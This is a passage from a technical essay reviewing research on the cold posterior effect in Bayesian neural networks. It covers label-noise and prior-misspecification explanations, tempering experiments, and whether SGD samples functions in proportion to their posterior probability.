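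$$\mathbb E[f_y]=\frac{1+1/T}{C+1/T}.$$

With 100 classes, this is 2/101 at T = 1, so after being told the label the model is only about 2% confident in it. At T = 0.01, confidence rises to 101/200:

| Temperature | 10 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 50.5% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 91% |

These figures assume that the weight prior implies a uniform distribution over $f$, independently for each photo. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that real priors are different, and the difference is large. Wenzel and colleagues' cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 at T = 1 was 0.358, or a typical probability of $e^{-0.358}\approx 0.70$ for the correct label. That is far above the 18% in the table, even though they measured it on new photos. A real network shares its weights across all photos, so each label is also evidence for the labels of similar photos. The derivation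 shows how cooling changes the weight of one label, but we can't use it to predict how underconfident a real network will be.

It also suggests an alternative to cooling. Raising the $\alpha$ of the observed class makes the model more confident, but so does lowering the $\alpha$'s of all the others. In the noisy Dirichlet model, which Kapoor and colleagues adapted from work on Gaussian processes, every class starts at a small value $\alpha_\epsilon$, and the observed label adds 1 to its class. The expected confidence is then

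$$\mathbb E[f_y]=\frac{1+\alpha_\epsilon}{1+C\alpha_\epsilon},$$

which for 100 classes and $\alpha_\epsilon=0.01$ is again 50.5%. The contribution of one photo factors into the ordinary likelihood $f_y$ and a Dirichlet density with every $\alpha$ equal to $\alpha_\epsilon$. This density doesn't depend on the label, so it can count as part of the prior. It favors networks that are confident in some class for each training photo, without specifying which one.

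Kapoor and colleagues tested the noisy Dirichlet model on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and $\alpha_\epsilon = 10^{-6}$. The ordinary softmax likelihood worked best at T = 0.001. With the noisy Dirichlet model, accuracy was roughly constant across temperatures, and T = 1 gave close to the best result. Changing the model made cooling unnecessary, which is good evidence that the cold posterior was compensating for something in the original model.

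The experiment replaced the exact model with a Gaussian approximation, which was numerically more stable and turns classification into regression on the network's raw scores. With $\alpha_\epsilon=10^{-6}$, the target is about −0.3 for the observed class and −20.7 for every other class. The experiment therefore changed the form of the loss as well as the assumed noise, and either change might have helped. Arbel and colleagues, reviewing this work, conclude that modelling aleatoric uncertainty correctly only partly alleviates the cold posterior effect.

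Kapoor and colleagues also added known amounts of label noise to CIFAR-10 and to the harder Tiny ImageNet, which has more classes. The best value of $T$ or $\alpha_\epsilon$ depended on the noise level, as the explanation predicts. At high noise levels on Tiny ImageNet, the noisy Dirichlet model did much better than tempering, so the two methods are not interchangeable in practice.

### Whether a cold posterior is still Bayesian

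Cooling may be a legitimate part of Bayesian modelling if it corrects a wrong assumption about noise. Wilson and Izmailov argue that it is legitimate, because Bayesian methods combine honest beliefs with data, and nobody honestly believes that a neural network with a standard prior is a correct model. A tempered posterior that allows for the model being wrong can be closer to a person's real beliefs than the untempered one.

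They answer the complaint that cooling counts the data more than once by arguing that empirical Bayes does something similar. This common practice sets the prior's parameters by maximizing the marginal likelihood of the training data, then uses the same data again to compute the posterior. They also note that raising the likelihood to the power $1/T$ amounts to choosing a different likelihood, under which the cold posterior is the ordinary Bayes posterior.

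Wenzel and colleagues object that the powered likelihood is not a probability distribution over labels. With network A from the earlier example and T = 1/3, the probabilities of "cat" and "dog" become 0.729 and 0.001, which sum to 0.73. One could assign the missing 0.27 to an extra class that never occurs in the training data, but they reject this as incoherent. Kapoor and colleagues reply that an unobserved class may be reasonable. In Aitchison's model, the extra class represents photos discarded because the three labellers disagree, which happens with probability 0.27.

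Kapoor and colleagues also offer the Dirichlet interpretation, in which T = 0.001 means that we observed each label 1,000 times. This is not as uncontroversial as they claim, because nobody collected those labels. A better argument for the interpretation is that if we are certain the next 999 people would give the same label, seeing their answers could not change our beliefs. We should therefore already believe what we would believe after seeing them. The untempered model leaves out this certainty, and cooling adds it. How far to cool then depends on how certain we are that other people would give the same label.

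*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* settles the mathematical part of the dispute. Write $\lambda=1/T$ and split the powered likelihood of each example into two factors:

$$p(y\mid x,\theta)^\lambda=\frac{p(y\mid x,\theta)^\lambda}{\sum_{y'}p(y'\mid x,\theta)^\lambda}\times\sum_{y'}p(y'\mid x,\theta)^\lambda.$$

The fraction sums to 1 over the labels, so it is a valid likelihood. The sum at the end doesn't depend on the observed label, so we can move it into the prior. Every likelihood-tempered posterior of a classifier is therefore the exact Bayes posterior of another model, whose prior depends on the training photos but not on their labels. For $\lambda>1$, this prior favors networks that give confident answers on those photos. In the cat example with $\lambda=3$, the sum is 0.73 for A and 0.28 for B, which are also the probabilities of consensus in Aitchison's model.

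An experiment by Kapoor and colleagues on CIFAR-10 suggests that the extra term in the prior matters more than the sharpened likelihood. When they used the sharpened likelihood without that term, no temperature matched the performance of ordinary tempering, and the cold posterior effect remained. The sharpened likelihood turns even moderate confidence into near certainty, so at a very low temperature, a network that gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 scores almost as well as one that gives it 0.99. The benefit of cooling seems to depend on the extra term, which rewards confidence directly. The dispute over whether to blame the likelihood or the prior is therefore partly about which of the two should include that term.

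The predictions still depart from Bayes' rule. As Wilson and Izmailov acknowledge, two models can have the same posterior and predict differently. Someone using the new model consistently would predict with the sharpened likelihood, which turns network A's 0.9 into 0.9986. Researchers who measure the cold posterior effect normally combine the cold posterior with the original likelihood and predict 0.9. Under Aitchison's theory, that combination is right for uncurated photos with one labeller each. But Noci and colleagues tested their networks on such photos when they curated only the training set, and the effect did not appear.

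### Misspecification can call for cooling or warming

Misspecification alone doesn't determine whether a model needs cooling or warming. According to Yijie Zhang's thesis, it produces the cold posterior effect only when the T = 1 posterior underfits, as it does with augmentation. For likelihood tempering, the thesis also proves an exact identity:

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\text{test loss}=\text{training loss after one more example}-\text{current training loss}.$$

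Here the test loss is the expected negative log score of the model average. The training loss is the average of $-\log p(\mathcal D\mid\theta)$ over the posterior, always on the original data. The first term on the right is the training loss after updating the posterior on one fresh example, averaged over all the fresh examples we might have drawn. Slight cooling helps exactly when updating on a fresh example would, on average, make the model fit the original data better.

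The identity agrees with the theorem that T = 1 is best for a correct model. If fresh labels follow the model's own predictions, the possible updates cancel on average, the training loss stays the same, and the derivative is zero. If fresh labels are cleaner than the model predicts, updating on one tends to shift the posterior toward more confident networks, which also fit the old labels better.

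The thesis shows that in exact linear regression, a cold posterior is best when the model overestimates the noise, and a warm one is best when it underestimates the noise. A badly chosen prior could also cause underfitting and make a cold posterior best. When the model overestimated the noise, cooling helped much less with 50 data points than with 5, because one more example hardly changes a posterior that is already concentrated.

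An overestimate of label noise, the softened likelihood under augmentation and an overly restrictive prior are all proposed causes that can make the posterior underfit. Aitchison found that tempering also greatly improved the MAP estimate of a ResNet-18 without batch normalization. A MAP estimate has no posterior spread to reduce, so the gain must have come from giving the data more weight relative to the prior.

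But these causes all produce underfitting, so finding it doesn't tell us which one is present. The result also describes only small changes around T = 1, so it could miss a case where slight cooling hurts and strong cooling helps. And it covers only likelihood tempering. Cooling need not improve the training fit under full tempering, which Wenzel and colleagues used. The thesis suggests that this is why larger networks showed a stronger effect in their experiments and a weaker one in its own.

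Statisticians had studied the opposite problem years earlier. Peter Grünwald's SafeBayes is a method for choosing the temperature when a model is wrong. It goes through the training data in order and favors temperatures at which the posterior from the earlier examples predicts the next one well. Noci and colleagues describe a typical case, in which the modeller assumes a constant noise level but the real level varies from point to point. The posterior then overfits even though the prior is good, and a temperature above 1 helps by giving the data less weight.

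They suggest that the prior in Grünwald's examples favored simple functions, so giving it more weight helped, while the usual priors for neural networks may favor functions that are too complicated. They say that this literature considers only temperatures above 1. Wilson and Izmailov, however, report that several of the papers also found cases where a temperature below 1 was better, even with a correct model.

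### The cost of fitting the temperature

Researchers usually find the best temperature by trying several and comparing results on held-out data. For someone who only wants good predictions, this is ordinary tuning. Adlam and colleagues show that tuning the temperature in Gaussian-process regression is directly analogous to empirical Bayes, since changing the temperature amounts to rescaling the prior and the noise. Arbel and colleagues add that some of the tightest bounds on test error also contain a temperature, which sets the balance between prior and data.

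For a classifier, though, we can't choose $T$ by maximizing the marginal likelihood with the powered likelihood substituted in, $\int p(\mathcal D\mid\theta)^{1/T}p(\theta)\,d\theta$. Each label's probability is at most 1, so a larger $T$ can only increase this integral, and maximizing it would always favor ignoring the data. We would need to normalize the powered likelihood or use held-out examples, and nearly everyone does the latter.

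The best value of $T$ is weak evidence for any particular cause, because excess assumed noise, augmentation, a poor approximation and a restrictive prior can each lower it. If $1/T$ is read as the number of labellers per picture, a best value of $T = 0.001$ would mean that 1,000 people agreed on every CIFAR-10 picture. In the CIFAR-10H experiment, ten labels per picture were enough to make cooling unnecessary. That experiment used different networks and training sets, but its pictures came from the same curation process, so the fitted temperature clearly reflects more than curation.

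Choosing the temperature by held-out performance, rather than deriving it from Bayes' rule, especially weakens the claim that the Bayes posterior explains good generalization. A sufficiently cold Bayesian average is close to an ordinary trained network or an ensemble of them, so a theory that allows any temperature includes the networks whose success it is supposed to explain. To make the label-noise explanation predictive, researchers would have to estimate the noise first, for example from how often people disagree about the pictures, and use it to fix $T$ or $\alpha_\epsilon$ before looking at the test results. Kapoor and colleagues came close when they added known amounts of noise, but they too reported the settings that performed best.

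## A misspecified prior as the cause

A posterior can fit the data too loosely because of its prior, even when its likelihood is right. Wenzel and colleagues suspected the standard Gaussian prior, which researchers chose mostly for convenience, since nobody knows what a single weight in a deep network ought to be. If this prior gives too much probability to functions that predict badly, and the data are too few to correct this, then cooling could help by reducing their share of the average.

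### How a weight prior becomes a prior over functions

A Gaussian prior with variance 1 on each weight is less neutral than it looks, because its effects compound from layer to layer. In a fully connected network with 100 units per layer and ReLU activations, which replace negative inputs with zero, each unit adds up 100 outputs from the previous layer, multiplied by independent weights of variance 1. This multiplies the variance of the signal by about 50 per layer, so three layers multiply the variance by about 125,000 and the standard deviation by about 350. The softmax turns gaps of that size between class scores into probabilities close to 0 or 1, so a typical function drawn from this prior gives one class almost all the probability on every input.

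He scaling prevents this growth, but random functions still become more uniform with depth. Suppose that, across random draws of the weights, a unit's inputs for two different pictures have correlation $\rho$. In a very wide ReLU network with He scaling and no bias terms, the correlation one layer later is

$$\rho'=\frac{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}+\rho\,(\pi-\arccos\rho)}{\pi}.$$

In a random network, the correlation between two images that starts at 0 rises to 0.32 after one layer, 0.74 after five and 0.87 after ten. A deep random network therefore tends to give every image a similar output, which may partly explain why the networks Wenzel and colleagues drew from their prior assigned the same few classes to all of CIFAR-10.

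*Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights* (2024) points out that depth also makes extreme outputs more common than under a Gaussian. The simplest case is a chain of $L$ layers with one unit each and no ReLU, which multiplies its input by a product of $L$ Gaussian weights. If each weight has variance 1, so does the product, but its average fourth power is $3^L$, which is 3 for one layer and 243 for five. Most of these functions are nearly flat, and a few are very steep.

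### Why the data may not override the prior

The prior usually hardly matters when a model has three weights and a thousand data points. In *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, Noci and colleagues argue that it matters more in deep networks because they typically have at least as many weights as examples. The CNN-LSTM for film reviews has 2.7 million weights, or roughly a hundred per training review.

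Linear regression shows the problem most clearly. A dataset of $n$ examples can constrain at most $n$ directions in weight space. In every other direction the posterior equals the prior, whatever the labels are, so predictions for new inputs that depend on those directions retain the prior's uncertainty about them.

The shape of the prior also determines how much evidence it takes to make one weight large. Under a Gaussian prior, moving a weight from 0 to 10 standard deviations lowers the log posterior by 50. Raising the probability of the correct label on one photo from 0.5 to nearly 1 raises the log posterior by 0.69, so about 72 photos have to improve that much to offset the large weight. Under a Laplace prior with the same variance, whose density falls off as $e^{-|\theta|/b}$, the same move lowers it by about 14, and about 20 photos are enough.

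### Priors modelled on trained weights

If the Gaussian prior is wrong, the weights of ordinary trained networks may suggest a better one. In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) trained several networks by SGD and examined the learned weights. They left out weight decay so that no prior would shape those weights.

In a fully connected network trained on MNIST, the weights were heavy-tailed, with very large values more common than under a Gaussian. A Laplace distribution fitted them reasonably well. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers were somewhat heavy-tailed and the later ones were close to Gaussian. The convolutional networks also had strong correlations within their filters, the 3 × 3 grids of weights that they slide across an image, and neighboring weights tended to have similar values.

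The researchers then built these patterns into priors. They tried two heavy-tailed priors, Laplace and Student-t, and a correlated Gaussian in which two weights $d$ pixels apart in a filter have correlation $e^{-d}$, which is 0.37 for adjacent weights and 0.06 for opposite corners. They ran SG-MCMC for 2,700 epochs per chain, with five chains per setting, and plotted the results without printing the error rates.

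| Network | Heavy-tailed priors | Correlated prior |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST and FashionMNIST | Better predictions at T = 1; effect gone or reversed | Not tested |
| Small convolutional, same datasets | Effect gone, but the Gaussian often did better when cooled | Better predictions; effect remained |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 with augmentation | Little benefit | Better predictions; effect slightly stronger |

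The results for fully connected networks are the best evidence that a misspecified prior caused the cold posterior effect, because the new priors improved predictions at T = 1 as well as removing the benefit of cooling. Sampling was also more reliable for these networks, whose $\hat R$ values for the test loss were at most 1.007, whereas some ResNet values exceeded 1.1.

The results for the small convolutional networks are less convincing because the prior removed the cold posterior effect partly by making cold posteriors worse. For the ResNet, data augmentation mattered more than the prior, and turning augmentation off nearly removed the effect. Fortuin and colleagues also tried nine small regression datasets, where T = 1 was best and no single prior was best overall. But the $\hat R$ values for these datasets were between about 1.5 and 2.5, so the chains had not converged.

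A prior chosen to resemble the weights found by SGD may improve a Bayesian network, but it can't independently explain why SGD finds weights that generalize.

### Shrinking the dataset

A bad prior should do the most damage when data are scarce, but Wenzel and colleagues' test of this was inconclusive. Noci and colleagues tested it again by training a ResNet-20 without data augmentation on random subsets of SVHN, ranging from 4,096 to 32,768 images. They used longer sampling cycles for smaller subsets to keep the number of gradient steps constant, and tempered the full posterior so that lowering the temperature would not change the balance between prior and likelihood.

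T = 1 was close to the best temperature on the full dataset, but cooling helped on the subsets, and it helped more on smaller ones. The results were almost identical when small subsets got fewer gradient steps. The same trend appeared on MNIST and IMDB, but there was almost no effect on CIFAR-10, even with few photos. The same prior and architecture can evidently suit one task better than another.

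Some researchers take the larger benefit of cooling on small datasets as a strong indication that the prior is at fault. But the same pattern can occur when the model overestimates the noise, as Yijie Zhang's thesis shows for linear regression. The best temperature is more informative than the size of the benefit.

For example, suppose we estimate an unknown mean from $n$ measurements and score the posterior by the log density it gives to the true mean. Full tempering doesn't move the center of this posterior, so the best temperature makes its variance equal to its actual average squared error. Consider two mistakes. In one, the prior variance is 4 when the true means vary with variance 1, and the noise variance of 1 is right. In the other, the prior variance of 1 is right, but we assume a noise variance of 1 when it is really 0.25. The best temperatures are

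$$T_{\text{prior too wide}}=\frac{1+16n}{4(1+4n)},\qquad T_{\text{noise too high}}=\frac{1+n/4}{1+n}.$$

| Measurements | Best T, prior too wide | Best T, noise too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.26 |

With more data, the best temperature approaches 1 if the prior is too wide, but stays well below 1 if the assumed noise is too high. The SVHN results look more like the first pattern, which supports Noci and colleagues' conclusion. This support is weaker than it appears from the table, because the test loss of a network with plenty of data may barely depend on temperature, making the best temperature hard to measure. A prior that is too narrow can also raise the best temperature above 1. For example, if the prior variance were 1 and the true variance 4, the best temperature for a single measurement would be 2.5.

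### A boundary that should be straight

Noci and colleagues also built a problem with a known right answer. They drew points from two Gaussian clusters in the plane, centered at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), each with variance 1 in every direction. The best boundary between the classes is the straight line $x_2=-x_1$, which misclassifies about 8% of points because the clusters overlap. They fitted a network with one hidden layer of 20 units and used all the data at every sampling step.

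Cooling again helped most on the smallest datasets. With 32 points, the average at T = 1 had a more complicated boundary than the average at T = 0.01. The researchers suggest that standard Gaussian priors may give too much weight to complicated functions. This seems to conflict with the common claim that network priors favor simple functions, but both could be true if that preference is too weak for 32 noisy points.

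This small experiment isolates the prior better than the experiments on photos do. When the classes are equally common, the true log-odds are $2(x_1+x_2)$, which a ReLU network can represent exactly, so the likelihood is correct. The data were not augmented or curated. The prior and any remaining sampling error are therefore the only possible causes left for any cold posterior effect.

Full tempering at T = 0.01 also makes the Gaussian prior's variance 100 times smaller. Typical weights under the prior are then a tenth as large, so sharp bends in the boundary are less likely. The simpler boundary may therefore come as much from the narrower prior as from counting the data more heavily, and a narrower prior at T = 1 might have worked as well.

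### Replacing cooling with a preference for confidence

Kapoor and colleagues' noisy Dirichlet model made cooling unnecessary. In *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, Marek, Paige and Izmailov separated the model into a prior and a likelihood that is quadratic in the log probabilities. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-20, neither part alone matched the accuracy of a cold posterior, so the model's success did not come from its prior alone.

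Widening the Gaussian prior, an obvious alternative, makes networks drawn from it more confident in their predictions, but Marek and colleagues found that confidence before seeing the data did not carry over to confidence afterwards. They tried 15 prior scales at 16 temperatures. At T = 1, the networks had low confidence on the training photos at every scale. At cold temperatures, they could reach 99% confidence even when the confidence of networks drawn from the prior was close to the 10% minimum.

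They therefore rewarded confidence on the training photos directly. An ordinary Dirichlet density doesn't work as a prior over weights, because increasing one output bias without limit sends some class probabilities to zero and the density to infinity. Their DirClip prior sets a floor $v$, such as −10, on each log probability. For one photo with class probabilities $f_1,\dots,f_C$, its log density is

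$$(\alpha-1)\sum_{c=1}^{C}\max(\log f_c,\,v)+\text{constant}.$$

The prior has no effect at $\alpha=1$, and smaller values favor predictions that give some classes very little probability. With the ordinary likelihood at T = 1, lowering $\alpha$ raised training accuracy from 88% to 99% and test accuracy from 89% to almost 94%, which is nearly as high as a cold posterior's test accuracy.

This shows that high accuracy doesn't require tempering, but the prior has serious practical problems. It favors confidence in a wrong class as much as in the right one, so the gradient can push an early mistake further in the wrong direction. Marek and colleagues show that this can happen when $\alpha$ is below about $(C-2)/C$, or 0.8 for ten classes. When they used values below that threshold, networks started from random weights fell to 10% accuracy, and the sampler worked only if they first trained a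 network with SGD to 100% training accuracy.

The DirClip prior also favors tiny class probabilities more than confidence in a single class. With three classes, a prediction that is nearly tied between two and gives the third almost no probability can have about 300 times the prior density of a prediction that puts 99% on one class. Individual networks sampled under this prior gave the correct label a probability below 1 in 22,000 on almost 10% of test photos, which the cold networks never did. Averaging more networks reduces this problem, but the DirClip prior needed about 200 networks to reach a test likelihood that the cold posterior reached with about 20.

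A second proposal favors a high largest class probability directly, with a prior density proportional to $(\max_c f_c)^{1/T-1}$. Suppose $T=1/3$ and the input is a photo of a cat. If a network gives "cat" probability 0.9, the prior times the ordinary likelihood is $0.9^2\times0.9=0.729$, the same as the cold likelihood. If it gives "cat" only 0.1 and "dog" 0.9, the product is $0.9^2\times0.1=0.081$, but the cold likelihood is 0.001. With two classes and $T$ below 1/2, the product has a second peak where the correct class has probability $T$, and a sampler can get stuck there. Marek and colleagues prove that this posterior approaches the cold likelihood as $T$ goes to 0, but they could not sample from it.

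All the CIFAR-10 experiments in the DirClip paper used data augmentation, which softens the likelihood. The result therefore shows that a prior can compensate for a softened likelihood, but not that the Gaussian prior caused the underfitting.

### Cold posteriors in reinforcement learning

*Priors Matter* (van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan, 2025) studies deep Q-learning in an experiment without augmentation or curated photos. In deep Q-learning, a network learns by trial and error to predict the total future reward of each action. Training reduces the temporal difference error, which is the gap between the network's prediction for an action and the sum of the reward received and its prediction for the next situation. The usual Bayesian version assumes that these errors are Gaussian and gives the weights a Gaussian prior. The agent explores by sampling a network from the posterior and acting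 on its predictions for a while.

A reinforcement learning agent's average scores over 50 runs rose on four simplified Atari games as the temperature fell from 1 to 0, even on the game for which the researchers had tuned the settings at T = 1. Cooling also helped on Deep Sea, a task designed to test exploration. It might have been expected to hurt, because too narrow a posterior could stop the agent from ever trying a good action. Unlike accuracy on fixed held-out data, these scores also depend on how temperature affects the experiences the agent collects.

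The researchers then compared the assumed prior with the weights of Q-networks trained on 18 benchmark tasks, and again found heavy tails that a Laplace distribution fitted much better than a Gaussian. Switching to a Laplace prior with the same standard deviation improved scores at T = 1 without retuning. A more flexible prior, fitted layer by layer to trained weights from tasks other than the Atari games, raised scores further and almost closed the gap with T = 0 in three of the four games. Neither prior made much difference at T = 0, so the improvement did not come from better regularization in general.

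The likelihood was wrong as well. Statistical tests rejected a Gaussian distribution of the errors on every task, and the shape of the error distribution varied greatly between tasks. When van der Vaart and colleagues replaced the Gaussian with a distribution fitted to the errors of an already trained agent, T = 1 outperformed T = 0 in three games, and in the fourth the agent learned nothing. But at both temperatures, agents did much worse than with the learned prior alone, which the researchers attribute to a sharply peaked likelihood that is hard to optimize. Since the cold posterior effect disappeared while performance got worse, its absence is weak evidence that a model is right.

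### Evidence that the prior hardly matters

The HMC study found little sensitivity to the prior. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov and colleagues varied the variance of the Gaussian prior on CIFAR-10 and IMDB, drawing 40 samples from one chain at each setting. Very small variances hurt performance, but a wide range worked well, and every variance they tried beat SGD. They also compared three families of prior on IMDB at T = 1, with 80 samples each:

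| Prior | Accuracy | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 86.6% | −0.311 |
| Mixture of two Gaussians | 86.3% | −0.317 |
| Logistic | 86.9% | −0.304 |

They conclude that the architecture shapes the prior over functions more than the weight prior does. Their chains were short, but a badly misspecified prior should still have produced larger differences than they found.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the researchers tested different priors. Excess kurtosis, a standard measure of heavy tails, is 0 for a Gaussian, 1.2 for a logistic distribution, 3 for a Laplace, and infinite for the Student-t that Fortuin and colleagues used. The HMC study therefore covered only mild departures from the Gaussian, though the logistic prior still did slightly better than the Gaussian.

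The architectures also differed. Heavy tails helped most in fully connected networks, which are not designed around the spatial structure of images. Fortuin and colleagues found little benefit from heavy tails on ResNets either, and Cheng and colleagues later found that accuracy curves for different priors mostly overlapped on convolutional networks. The amount of data may also matter, since the HMC study used 40,960 photos and the effect on SVHN was strongest with 4,096.

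Changing the scale of a Gaussian prior on the weights has only a weak effect on the prior over functions. In their HMC study, Izmailov and colleagues suggest that beyond a certain variance, the networks are so confident that larger weights make no difference, while averaging their predictions keeps the result well calibrated. Marek and colleagues found low confidence at T = 1 at every scale, but they used data augmentation and the HMC study did not. Scale had little influence in both studies, whereas the DirClip prior, which acts on the network's predictions, changed accuracy by several points.

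### Telling a bad prior from a bad likelihood

The posterior alone can't show whether the prior or the likelihood is wrong, because any factor that doesn't depend on the labels can belong to either. Researchers need outside information about one of them. For the likelihood, they can collect repeated human labels to measure how often people disagree about a photo. If cooling still helps after the model's noise level matches that disagreement, with no data augmentation and accurate sampling, the prior is the most likely cause.

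A stricter test could extend the two-cluster experiment to real photos with simulated labels. Researchers would draw one random label per photo from a trained network's output probabilities, then fit the same architecture to those labels, so the likelihood would be correct by construction. If HMC still predicted best below T = 1 on small subsets, and the best temperature approached 1 as the subsets grew, a bad prior would be the natural explanation. As a control, they could repeat the test many times with labelling networks drawn from the prior. T = 1 should then be best on average at every subset size.

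## The claim that ordinary training resembles Bayesian sampling

The temperature experiments test how well an average over a posterior predicts. They don't directly test the separate Bayesian claim that SGD finds each function about as often as its posterior probability implies. That claim matters more for explaining ordinary networks, since their users rarely average over a posterior.

The argument for this claim starts from the fact that many weight settings compute the same function. If the functions that generalize well account for most of the weight settings that fit the training data, then any method that finds a fit without strongly favoring bad ones will probably find a good one. This idea, called the volume hypothesis, would explain why a network that can memorize random labels still generalizes from true ones. Under this hypothesis, the memorizing functions fill very little of weight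 space, so training finds them only when nothing better fits.

It would also explain why the choice of optimizer often matters little. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) cites earlier experiments in which gradient descent without random batches came within a few percent of SGD's test performance.

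### Random weights tend to give simple functions

Consider a single unit that takes seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if their weighted sum is positive and 0 otherwise. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are $2^{128}$ (about $3\times10^{38}$) ways to assign an output to every combination. If we draw the seven weights independently from a Gaussian with mean zero, they are all negative with probability 1/128, and the unit then outputs 0 for every combination. This very simple function therefore has a probability of almost 1%, compared with about $3\times10^{-39}$ if every assignment were equally likely.

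A single unit can compute only a small fraction of these functions, so Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, which can compute almost all of them. They studied its parameter-function map, which takes each weight setting to the function the network computes, by sampling up to 10 billion random weight settings and counting how often each function appeared.

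The $r$-th most common function had a probability of about $1/(89r)$, or 1.1% for the first and 0.001% for the thousandth. Extending this curve to all the functions gives probabilities that span 39 orders of magnitude, but 10 billion draws are enough to confirm only about the first eight. The curve barely changed when the researchers drew the weights from other Gaussian or uniform distributions.

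The common functions were also simple. The researchers measured this with Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is roughly the number of distinct patterns needed to write out a function's 128 outputs. They had expected the result from a bound in algorithmic information theory:

$$P(f)\le 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}.$$

Here $P(f)$ is the probability that random weights give the function $f$, and $\tilde K(f)$ approximates the length in bits of the shortest program that produces $f$. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the architecture but not on $f$. If $a=1$, a function that takes ten more bits to describe has an upper limit on its probability about 1,000 times lower. Because the bound is only an upper limit, a particular simple function can still be rare. The researchers acknowledge that the bound doesn't prove that a network is biased at all, so the counts are needed as evidence.

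A preference for simple functions helps only if the target function is simple, and the same network generalized worse when the target was more complex. Valle Pérez and colleagues expect most real tasks to have enough structure for the preference to help.

To connect the preference with test error, they used a relative of the bound that Wilson cites. Let $P(U)$ be the probability that random weights fit all $m$ training labels in a two-class problem. If training picks among the fitting functions in proportion to their prior probabilities, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the average test error $\epsilon$ satisfies

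$$-\ln(1-\epsilon)\le\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(U)}+\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}.$$

With 10,000 images and random labels, $P(U)$ is $2^{-10{,}000}$ on average. With $\delta=0.05$, the bound is then about 50%, which is chance level. If the true labels had a probability of $e^{-1000}$, which is vastly larger, the bound would be just under 10%. Bounds computed by estimating $P(U)$ with a Gaussian process were fairly tight for several architectures on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and they rose and fell with the true error.

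For ordinary networks, however, the bound assumes that SGD samples the zero-error region almost uniformly, an assumption the paper states only informally. If SGD were strongly biased toward some of the functions that fit the data, their prior probabilities would no longer predict which ones it finds.

### How often SGD finds each function

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested that assumption directly. They used MNIST to classify digits as even or odd, with 10,000 training images and 100 test images. They treated two networks as the same function if their predictions matched on all 100 test images. That leaves $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) possible functions that fit the training set.

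To estimate how likely SGD was to produce each list of 100 predictions, they trained a million networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, each from independent random starting weights. They stopped each run at the first epoch in which the network got every training image right, then counted how often each list occurred.

It is impractical to estimate the Bayesian probabilities by drawing random weights and keeping the networks that fit all 10,000 labels, because almost none would fit. Mingard and colleagues instead used the Gaussian process that a network approaches as its layers become infinitely wide. For networks trained on squared error, they coded the two classes as −1 and 1, drew a million samples from the exact Gaussian-process posterior, and took the sign of each output as the predicted class.

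For networks trained on cross-entropy, they used a 0–1 likelihood, which is 1 if a function gets every training label right and 0 otherwise. The posterior is then the prior restricted to functions with no training errors. It has no exact formula, so they approximated it with a Gaussian using expectation propagation.

With squared error, the SGD and Bayesian probabilities of the common functions usually agreed within a factor of ten, although those probabilities were many orders of magnitude above the average of $10^{-30}$. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both methods. The 913 functions found in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples.

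The researchers found similar but often weaker correlations for convolutional networks on FashionMNIST, for a text network on IMDB reviews, and on a small ionosphere dataset. Four other optimizers related to SGD also gave strong correlations on MNIST.

A match across hundreds of functions contains less independent evidence than it seems to. Mingard and colleagues also found that mistakes on different test images were nearly independent, so one can estimate a function's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its outcomes on each image. Suppose networks misclassify one image in 10% of runs, another in 5%, and no others. The four possible functions then have probabilities of 85.5%, 9.5%, 4.5% and 0.5%, and any two methods with the same two error rates must give all four functions the same probabilities. Much of the match may therefore arise because the same images out of the 100 are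 hard for both methods, which could also be true of quite different learning methods.

### What counts as a second-order difference

Mingard and colleagues conclude that the Bayesian posterior determines which functions SGD finds "to first order" and that training choices add second-order corrections. These corrections are small on a scale of 30 orders of magnitude, but their effect on test error is not always small. With Adam, a popular variant of SGD, and cross-entropy loss, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the average test error on MNIST from 1.13% to 2.67%. Quadrupling the learning rate then lowered it to 2.14%. With squared error loss, the trend with batch size was reversed.

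They defend the distinction by separating the question of why networks generalize at all from the question of how to make them generalize a little better. That seems fair here, since guessing would give a 50% error and every one of these settings gave less than 3%. It is harder to defend when some of the training labels are wrong:

| Task | Optimizer's average test error | Gaussian process's average test error |
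|---|---|---|
| MNIST, true labels | 1.88% | 1.61% |
| Ionosphere, 301 training examples | 4.59% | 5.41% |
| MNIST, 20% of training labels randomized | 13.4% | 5.80% |

In the last row, the functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the Bayesian probability but only 24.3% of the optimizer's. The optimizer found nearly all the functions that the Gaussian process favored, but most of its runs ended at functions that the Bayesian method did not find.

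Mingard and colleagues' explanation for the original match also accounts for this failure. They distinguish the volume of weight space that computes a function from the function's basin of attraction, which is the set of starting weights from which training reaches it. If the volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, functions with larger volumes probably tend to have larger basins, whatever the details of the optimizer. Randomized labels make the volumes less unequal, so the optimizer's details matter more. On this account, SGD resembles Bayesian sampling when the posterior strongly favors a few functions, and should resemble it less on other tasks.

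Mingard, Rees and colleagues developed the argument in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), again using Boolean functions. They varied how strongly networks prefer simple functions by changing the size of the initial weights. Larger weights move a network from an "ordered" regime to a "chaotic" one, where the preference is weaker. They combined the resulting priors with an approximate likelihood and could predict which functions SGD would find.

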